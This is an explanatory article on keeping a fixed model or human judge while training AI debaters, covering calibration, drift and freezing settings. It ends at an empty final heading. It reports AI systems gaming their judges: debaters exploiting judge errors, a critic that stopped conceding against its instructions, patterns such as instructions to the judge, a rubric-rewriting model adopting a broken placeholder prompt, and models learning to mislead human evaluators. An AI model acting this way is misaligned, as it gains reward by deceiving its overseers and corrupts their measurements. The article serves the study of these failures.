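# Keeping a fixed judge to score debaters during AI debate training

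## What a fixed judge does in debate training

Debate training is a way to teach AI language models to answer questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that it wins more often. The judge can be a person, but in training experiments so far it has usually been another language model, often a weaker one. Debate training is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

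Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains only what the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but only has to rule on one small claim that is easy to assess. Two capable opponents picked out the consideration that mattered, so nobody had to list every other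 one for and against both places.

The case for debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and training a model to win also trains it to tell the truth. They treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a theoretical argument in which the judge is a fixed procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast. In a two-step debate on a question q, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob could make. Longer debates add more alternations. With polynomially many steps, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory however long the computation takes.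 A judge who checks a single answer with no opponent reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The argument assumes that H never errs about the final statement. Researchers can keep a language model judge fixed, but they can't make it infallible, and most of the difficulty with fixed judges comes from their errors.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, each output a model produces receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. Usually one model plays both sides under different prompts, which is called self-play, so each debater's opponent improves as it does.

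In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a fixed judge to train current models through debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) A proposer writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic reads the solution and argues against it. The judge, a smaller model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if six verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both players' outputs are used to update the same weights, while the judge's weights never change.

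Training pushes debaters to win the judge's verdict, even when that conflicts with their instructions. The default prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic got a higher reward whenever the proposer lost, and by the end of the run it almost never conceded.

Other experiments convert verdicts into rewards differently. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had a model argue for each answer to a two-choice reading question and based the reward on the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, so a clear win earned a larger reward than a narrow one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) based the reward on the judge's expected confidence in a debater's side. In both cases the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see, which gave them an artificial advantage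 in knowledge. Assigning sides departs from the original proposal, where no one has to defend an answer they think is wrong.

### Consultancy, or the same judge with no opponent

Testing whether the opponent helps requires a baseline without one. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where one expert argues for the correct answer with 50% probability and for a wrong one otherwise.

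Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy with an assigned answer as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people's ratings supply the reward. They concede that it is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. A fairer version, open consultancy, lets the consultant argue for whichever answer it favours. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose the open version so that the consultant's only handicap would be the lack of a critic.

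Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases together, one for each answer, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Since the judge sees both sides in either setup, any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

All of these comparisons need the same judge in every condition. Arnesen and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any consultancy training, although the consultants were right only half the time. They fine-tuned the judge to correct this bias. If they had used the original judge for consultancy and the fine-tuned one for debate, the change of judge alone would have made debate look better.

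In the even simpler baseline of the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer submits a solution and the judge rules on it. This is ordinary training of one model against an AI judge, so findings from it apply to debate only by analogy.

### Why the scale has to stay still

A debater's win rate against a copy of itself doesn't show whether training has made it argue better. In a symmetrical debate, that rate stays at 50% throughout training. When the two players have different roles, the rate can settle elsewhere, but it may still hold steady while both players change quickly.

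Researchers who evolve competing robots met this problem long ago. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, studied simulated predators and prey. When both populations' scores stay flat, neither side may be improving, or both may be improving at the same rate. When one side's score rises, that side may have improved or its opponents may have got worse. This is called the Red Queen effect. Competing populations can also cycle, abandoning strategies and rediscovering them later, so that they keep beating their current opponents without improving overall. Irving and colleagues feared a similar cycle in debate, in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because nobody tells any, and then one of them wins for a while by lying again.

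Part of the remedy is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the debaters at particular moments in training, and play them against each other. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2026 by matching proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. This keeps the opponent fixed, but the judge must stay fixed too, as an invented example shows.

Take 100 two-choice questions with known answers. At the start of training the judge picks the right answer after 60 of the debates. At the end it picks the right answer after 75. Both the debaters and the judge have been learning in the meantime. Here are two histories that fit those figures:

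| Debaters | Judge | Correct verdicts if mainly the judge improved | Correct verdicts if mainly the debaters improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | early | 60 | 60 |
| late | early | 61 | 74 |
| early | late | 74 | 61 |
| late | late | 75 | 75 |

Someone who trains both and measures only at the start and the end sees the top and bottom rows, which are identical in the two histories. Someone who keeps the early judge throughout sees the top two rows, and can credit the change to the debaters because nothing else changed. (The win rate in self-play is 50% in every row.)

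The small experiment in Irving and colleagues' original debate paper already used a fixed judge. The judge was an image classifier, trained beforehand to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters then committed to rival labels and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the debate. Irving and colleagues argued that training the judge and debaters together would have been a particularly bad test, because it assumes access to the truth during the game, which debate should make unnecessary.

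In a second run of its 2023 work, Anthropic trained the judge on correct answers alongside the debaters instead of keeping it fixed, and reported accuracy separately for each saved version of the judge. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over fifty steps. Anthropic pooled results from the same range of debaters for every version, so the gain came from the judge. This method works only where correct answers exist to train on. For a new task, Anthropic proposed freezing the judge and continuing to train only the debaters.

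A judge can also stay fixed for a period before a better one replaces it, though the change disrupts scoring. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with self-improving AI agents rather than debaters. When a new evaluator takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, since keeping those scores would mix two scales. An agent's score can shift at the changeover even if the agent stays the same.

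### Three jobs that one judge often holds

"The judge" in this literature can mean three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One job of a fixed judge is to give reward. The judge that does this is called the training judge, and its mistakes affect what the debaters learn. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds reward from good work.

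Another use of a fixed judge is to compare checkpoints. A fixed judge used this way is called a reference judge. Consistency is its most important property, because a constant bias doesn't distort the comparison, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy still measures weight loss correctly.

Finally, the judge's verdict stands in for the truth. In experiments, an answer key can do this instead. Researchers call the key the ground truth, keep it from the judge, and use it to compute two quantities. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the key. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decided. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a set of debate experiments in 2026, treats proposer accuracy as the figure that ultimately matters. This makes sense because after training, a user can take the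 model's answer without holding a debate. There is no key for the questions on which people actually want debate, so people have to rely on the judge's verdict.

Arnesen and colleagues' experiment shows the division. One fine-tuned judge supplied the rewards and decided a round-robin tournament among the checkpoints, while the correct answers to the reading questions served as the ground truth. Most of the few published experiments also use one frozen judge for both reward and comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) name only three recent studies that trained models by debate.

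When a fixed judge supplies the reward, a rising win rate shows that the optimisation worked, but does not by itself show that the debaters improved. They could win more often by making better arguments or by triggering the judge's mistakes. Arcadia Alignment produced the second kind of rise without any training. On a set of coding problems with no critic involved, picking whichever candidate solution a weak judge scored highest raised the win rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the reward, either the ground truth or a held-out judge, whose verdicts are never used to reward the debaters.

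### How a fixed scale fails

A strictly frozen judge keeps the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and transcript format for the whole run. It can still fail as a measure in two ways.

Debaters can learn a fixed judge's errors and exploit them to win more verdicts without arguing or answering any better. This is called judge hacking. Keeping the judge fixed makes it easier in one respect, because a weakness discovered early in the run will still work at the end.

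Debaters can also start making arguments that the judge can't assess. Researchers test a judge on the transcripts they have, which come from untrained or lightly trained debaters. Later debaters may argue subtler points or write in a style that was absent from those transcripts, and the judge's verdicts may get worse even if no debater has learned to trick it. This change in the material is called distribution shift. Some of it may be present from the start. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judging a debate is already unfamiliar to models whose training mostly rewards answering questions directly.

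A judge's accuracy can change during training even when its weights are frozen. Freezing guarantees that the same judge scores a given transcript under the same conditions, but accuracy also depends on which transcripts the judge sees, and training is meant to change those. In the single-model baseline of the 2026 experiment, which had no critic, the frozen judge's agreement with the answer key fell steadily as training went on.

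## Choosing, testing and freezing a model as judge

Faults in a judge are easiest to fix before a run begins, because any later repair changes the scale used to score debaters. Most of the work on a frozen judge therefore comes before the first training step.

### How strong the judge should be

Most debate experiments use a judge weaker than the debaters to imitate people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. Kenton and colleagues also expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, in which case the judge will usually be a generation behind the debaters.

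In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues checked whether the judge was weaker than the debater. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debater solved slightly fewer at the start of training but quickly passed the judge. They also chose problems on which the debater still had room to improve, both as solver and as critic.

A small model is a doubtful substitute for human judges. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology in front of human judges and several weaker models. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.068). The comparison is imperfect because the models started with much higher accuracy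 than the people, but it gives little reason to assume that a protocol tuned on a weak model will suit human judges.

A developer who isn't trying to simulate anything has good reason to use the strongest judge available. A better judge makes fewer errors for debaters to find, and using an older one adds no safety if newer models are at least as trustworthy. People would still need to be able to check the small claims that decide debates, to tell whether the judge was ruling on them correctly. Even then, a strong judge probably isn't enough by itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that hard optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in training prevents it.

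The judge's strength can also change which protocol works best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step toward a consensus. With the weakest judges, the collaborative format outperformed debate by 6.3% on average. With two stronger tiers of judge, it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from only one pair of arguing models, because a second pair showed no real variation in judge ability, but they suggest choosing the judge and the protocol together.

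### Calibrating the verdicts

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for probabilities. If the reward is the judge's confidence, an overconfident judge gives a barely adequate case nearly as much reward as a very strong one. The model was also sycophantic, tending to agree with whoever was addressing it, which explains its bias towards lone consultants.

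Arnesen and colleagues corrected both faults by fine-tuning the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier studies. Each transcript came with a human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%. The tuned model learned to write out a confidence figure, but they got better calibration from the probability it assigned to each debater's name when it was about to name the winner. On transcripts held back from the tuning, the new judge was more accurate and better calibrated for both debate and consultancy.

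About 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. Training the judge on them anyway has some appeal, because it learns to imitate the human debate reader it stands in for. But it also learns the mistakes people make consistently.

This sort of calibration may not carry over to new speakers. The consultancy transcripts came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, while the consultant in the experiment was a small Llama 3 model. Before that consultant was trained against the judge, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, although the consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the consultant's arguments were worse or just unfamiliar.

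They also removed test questions that appeared in the tuning transcripts or were about the same short stories, leaving 433. Otherwise, the judge might have answered some questions using what it had learned about the stories during tuning.

### Testing whether the judge checks the arguments

A calibrated judge is of little use if it doesn't examine the debaters' claims. Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. They did not train any models, and the critic could agree with the proposer. They tested five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

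Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 on three pairings and made no detectable difference on the other two. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Accuracy alone makes a judge that approves everything look better than it is. On the grid puzzles, a judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.378 out of 1.

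Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, one programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Judging alone, the weaker model traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum and offered a failing case. The judge worked through an input with n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

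In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for zero as part of the program, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues then reviewed the judges' reasoning behind correct verdicts. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The judges in the three successful pairings checked in at least 91% of debates. A critic's presence seems to have led the weaker judges to summarise instead of checking.

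Even the high rates should be read with care, because they cover only correct verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also compared debates where the critic was right with those where it was wrong. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, one of those that checked almost every time, recall (the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably err more often on harder questions, which explains some of the fall, but Elasky and colleagues still concluded that much of the judging was probably rubber-stamping. The judge and critic in every pairing also came from the same or closely related model families, so they may have shared blind spots.

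The judge's own skill at the task poorly predicted how much it gained from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles unaided and gained 14 points from a critic, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Five pairings on two kinds of task are too few to show which ability matters. Elasky and colleagues offer the gap between critic and judge as a hypothesis that fits their results.

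Their later update added mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of model pair and subject. In one of those five, the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the same judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution with no further speeches. Consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate did no better than the solution alone. So a pilot test needs a condition in which the judge sees only the question and the answer.

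Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit on a small sample of the target task with known answers. The critic and the judge first classify the proposer's answers separately, to show whether the critic does better. The next step is to run short debates and read them to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or just paraphrases them. The answer key also needs checking, as they abandoned several datasets because too many labels were wrong.

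### Predicting which errors training will find

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of its mistakes a model will learn to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a way to predict, before training starts, which mistake the model will exploit first. Their evidence comes from training a single model with no critic, and their judges compared each answer with a reference answer, which a debate judge doesn't have.

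Training can reinforce a worthless pattern of answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = (share of responses that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

The expected number of wrongly rewarded responses in a training step is the number of responses, times the share that contain a given pattern, times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. If a step has 256 responses, the model produces the pattern in 3% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, then about 256 × 0.03 × 0.60 ≈ 4.6 responses are wrongly rewarded. A second pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses leads to about 1.2. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, but training would probably reinforce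 the first one sooner.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems against seven judges. They tracked 14 patterns of worthless answer, including content-free text, bare assertions of correctness and instructions to the judge. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the starting model produced the patterns on its own. It did so only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. They made three starting models this way, varying the rates so that each pattern appeared at a different rate in each.

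Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took off. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either a higher judge error rate or a higher rate of production by the model. The pattern with higher exposure took off every time, within the range of steps predicted from its exposure.

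Of two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit. It scored 97.9% on the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other, but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain worthless patterns, which rarely appear in an ordinary accuracy test.

Difficulty also mattered. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If q is the share of answers that the judge accepts, then in a group of eight each accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This weight was nearly 2 on hard problems, where q was about 0.2, and about 0.7 on easy ones, where q was about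 0.64. An undeserved reward therefore reinforced an answer more than twice as strongly on hard problems, where honest successes were rare. Debate researchers want to train on these problems.

Fixing the worst-looking flaw didn't help much. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In two, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most readily, and the same pattern won as before. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, and a different pattern took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Predictions made in advance were right for three of the four runs. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the winner.

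It would be a mistake to apply the numbers to debate, because they come from one small model with planted habits, and a large model may find tricks outside the 14 families. The calculation should transfer, with some changes. The judge's acceptance rate for a bad answer has to come from full transcripts that include the critic's reply, because a good critic lowers that rate. The critic also needs its own audit, covering patterns of objection that make the judge reject correct answers.

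### What has to stay fixed

Freezing the weights is the easy part. The verdict also depends on everything around the model, and a complete record of a frozen judge includes:

- the prompt, with its rules and the exact question that the judge answers
- whether the judge writes its reasoning before or after its verdict
- the sampling settings, the number of votes and the way of combining them
- the order of the speakers, or the rule for randomising it
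- the transcript format, including the number of turns, any word limits and what the judge can't see
- the code that turns the judge's output into a score
- a stored copy of the model

Small changes to the judge's prompt can greatly change the measured gain from debate. On one pairing, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 14.0 points with their usual prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. The usual prompt urged scepticism, which mostly made the judge reject more correct answers, particularly in consultancy.

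Adding a rule can change how a judge applies the rules already there. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and up to 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it read that rule alone, but found no violation when it read all 57 together. When judges read two rules together, their verdict conflicted with their verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, that rose to 40–80%, nearly always because the judge had become more lenient.

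Making the judge go through the rules one by one reduced the conflict for three models and increased it for two. None of this involved debates, but a researcher who adds a rule halfway through a run to stop one trick may well make the judge apply all the other rules less strictly. It's safer to settle the full list of rules before the run and test the judge with all of them.

The final test has to use cases that played no part in writing the prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5, while a second model repeatedly rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. With the finished prompt, the judge matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. Since the 54 include those 15, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.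 Some of the drop may come from the reference scores, because engineers rated the first 15 directories and a model calibrated to the engineers rated the rest.

Wahi rewrote the rubric over four rounds and saw no improvement on the full set. With the rubric unchanged, having the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more directories, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is reason enough to settle whether reasons or score come first before a run.

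The scoring code needs the same care. In an early version of Wahi's system, the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt as its best. An unreadable verdict should stop the run or at least appear in a count of failures.

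The exact question put to the judge matters because a critic can find a real flaw in the reasoning behind a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on the final answer. Elasky and colleagues found in pilot mathematics debates that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, so a sound objection to a step was poor evidence that the answer was wrong. Switching between grading the reasoning and grading the answer halfway through a run would effectively change the judge.

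Averaging more votes from the same judge reduces random error in the score but not the judge's bias. If the judge favours the proposer with probability 0.75 on each vote, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, and the average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.15. How the experimenter combines votes also changes the reward scale, even when the model stays the same. If five of eight votes favour the proposer, the reward is 0.625 with averaging and 1 with majority voting.

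Experiments differ in how they order the speakers. Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order in which the judge saw the debaters, Carro and colleagues produced every debate in both orders, and Elasky and colleagues put the critic second whenever two speeches were simultaneous. Any of these rules can work for a reference judge, but switching rules would shift the scores of a judge that favours the last speaker.

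The transcript format includes limits on what the debaters may show the judge. Kenton and colleagues hid both debaters' private reasoning from the judge and limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Raising the word limit partway through a run would change what the judge reads, even if the judge stayed the same.

Researchers can preserve an open-weight judge by storing its weights together with the software that runs them. The provider of a hosted model may update or withdraw it, even if researchers have fine-tuned it, as Arnesen and colleagues did through OpenAI's service. Researchers who have to use a hosted model can record the exact version, save every transcript and raw verdict, and periodically rescore a small set of old transcripts to check whether the verdicts have changed. If the provider withdraws the model, researchers will still have the saved verdicts but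 cannot score new checkpoints on the same scale.

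## Using a fixed panel of people

Researchers can store a model judge and run the identical copy a year later. They can fix the judging conditions for a human panel, but the judges themselves keep changing. Human panels are still worth using because debate training is meant to help people supervise AI, and only tests with people can show whether it does.

### What researchers can hold fixed

A researcher can fix who sits on the panel, what instructions and practice examples they get, how long they have, how much they earn, which tools they may use and which pool of questions the debates come from. Changing any of these can shift the scores, and they're easy to change by accident. In their study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet or chatbots, but adjusted the pay as the work went on. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour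 across five experiments. The variation probably mattered little in that study, but a panel that has to detect small changes over several months needs a constant rate of pay.

Judges on a fixed panel change in three ways, whatever the researcher does. They get tired, and they learn, for example, that a confident quotation may leave out the next sentence. They also come to recognise the debaters' habits, and may start trusting or distrusting a familiar style before weighing the argument. Some of this makes them better judges, but when the panel is meant to be a fixed reference, improvement is as much of a problem as decline, because either can look like a change in the debaters.

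### The same people or fresh people

A researcher can keep the same people throughout or choose new ones each time by the same procedure. Keeping the same people stops differences between individuals from affecting the comparison, but their learning and fatigue build up. New people bring no habits from earlier sessions, but one group may happen to be sharper or stricter than the last.

The error from the choice of people can be large. Suppose individual judges' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of a 20-person panel then has a standard error of 8/√20 ≈ 1.8 points from the choice of people alone, and the difference between two such panels has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Reducing this error takes more people, not more debates per person. Using fresh panels also depends on the recruitment pool staying the same, and an online platform's users may differ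 from one season to the next.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a real case, though it concerns an AI job interviewer and not debate. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews over about five months. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = the agent's reliability at the time + the reviewer's severity + noise

One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took about half the recordings. The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, which by itself lowered the average score by about 0.5 × 0.79 ≈ 0.4. This hid most of a real improvement of 0.53, so the raw scores looked flat. Because the two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate how much stricter the second was and correct for it.

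The correction assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If the first reviewer had slowly become more lenient, that change would have appeared in the corrected trend as improvement by the agent. A stable core of judges who overlap with newcomers therefore corrects for changes in the panel's membership, but not for drift, a gradual change in the judges' own standards.

### Running the sessions

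The simplest protection against drift is to save every transcript and have the panel judge them all after training, in random order, so that learning and fatigue affect early and late checkpoints alike. Researchers who want scores during the run can mix old and new transcripts in every session and compare them within that session, since a judge who has become stricter over time will be stricter with both.

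The judges must not know which checkpoint produced a transcript, so researchers have to remove dates and labels and keep the format identical. Style may still reveal the checkpoint. Researchers can easily test whether the blinding worked by asking judges at the end to guess which transcripts were newer.

Random order also matters within a session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model of rating with a separate term for each rater that lets the quality of the previous response affect how severely the rater scores the current one. If a panel always saw a weak debate from early in training just before a strong one from late in training, this effect could be mistaken for progress.

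Each session also needs some anchor transcripts, which are old debates with known answers and recorded verdicts, reused throughout the run. Different panel members should judge a given anchor at different times, so that nobody relies on memory. Rising accuracy on the anchors suggests that the judges have learned, and a changing share of verdicts for the proposer suggests that their bias toward one side has changed. Researchers should withhold the correct answers, and any bonus that would reveal them, until the end of the run, because feedback would train the judges. Anchors won't show whether a judge has learned to see through a habit that only the late debaters have, because the old transcripts don't contain it.

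Educational testing has used this method, called trend scoring, for decades. The National Center for Education Statistics runs the main American survey of school achievement. In 2022, 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million reading responses for it. Scorers see one response at a time, without the student's other answers. In large assessments, a second scorer marks about 5% of responses, and supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work. To check consistency across years, the system also gives current scorers responses from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old.

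Such a check should allow for some disagreement. NCES expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple two-point mathematics item but accepts 60% on a complex six-point essay, and it expects agreement across years to be close to the agreement among raters in the earlier year. Under the rule in an older NCES page, *t statistics*, scoring stops if the average change in score divided by its standard error falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. With large samples, about 15% of checks would raise a false alarm even when scoring is consistent, which is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a pause and some retraining. Retraining a debate panel in the middle of a run is riskier, because it may change how the panel judges everything else.

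The choice of old transcripts can make a panel seem to have drifted when it hasn't, as Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) showed in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. As an invented example for debate, suppose a panel judged 80% of the old debates correctly. If it judged them again without having changed, it would repeat 90% of its right verdicts and correct 40% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy would still be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. But if the researcher wants plenty of hard cases and picks 50 debates that the panel got right and 50 that it got wrong, the recorded accuracy on this set is 50%. The unchanged panel would now score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, and so would seem to have improved by 15 points.

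One remedy is to choose anchors in the same proportions as the original verdicts. The other is to have a second judge review the debates at the outset, then check whether the later panel corrects more of the first judge's errors than the second judge did. In simulations, Donoghue and Sgammato found that the ordinary paired test raised far too many false alarms when the rescored set had equal numbers of responses from each score level. Tests that compared like with like raised false alarms about 2% of the time or less, however the researcher chose the set. Detection was weakest with 50 rescored responses.

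Drift can be small when a programme monitors its raters well. According to the testing company Measurement Inc., Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) found that some essay scoring became slightly stricter and some moderately more lenient, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales that spanned hundreds. However, those raters worked from detailed scoring guides, and debate judges usually have much less guidance.

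A frozen model can also help reveal drift in people. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compares human reviews of machine-learning conference papers over eight years with a frozen model's scores for the same papers. A change in how a feature of the writing relates to the scores probably comes from the papers if it appears in both the human and model scores, and from the reviewers if it appears only in the human scores. The comparison can't show whether the reviewers' new preferences are better, and it is reliable only if the frozen model scores papers from every year equally well.

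### People judging before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people measure the effect of training on models that each worked alone, without a critic. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval, which were two reward models for the stories and two simple tests for the programs.

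For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which version they saw. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in that time. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Nobody judged the same question twice.

Training barely improved the answers, but it changed the arguments, and judges made more mistakes under the same time limit and instructions. Their error rate on the story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the other. On programs it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Wen and colleagues also analyzed the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, judges accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

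Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that roughly 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward model never saw the story. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and was left to learn to sound correct. When they fixed these faults for one of the two reward models and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the faults put back, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the earlier fall.

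Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that popular training software often truncates text and that people with little time can't check long articles either. Nobody in this exchange repeated the human study or retrained the programming model. The measurements still show that people under fixed conditions approved more wrong answers after this training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary, well-built training has the same effect.

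### What precision costs

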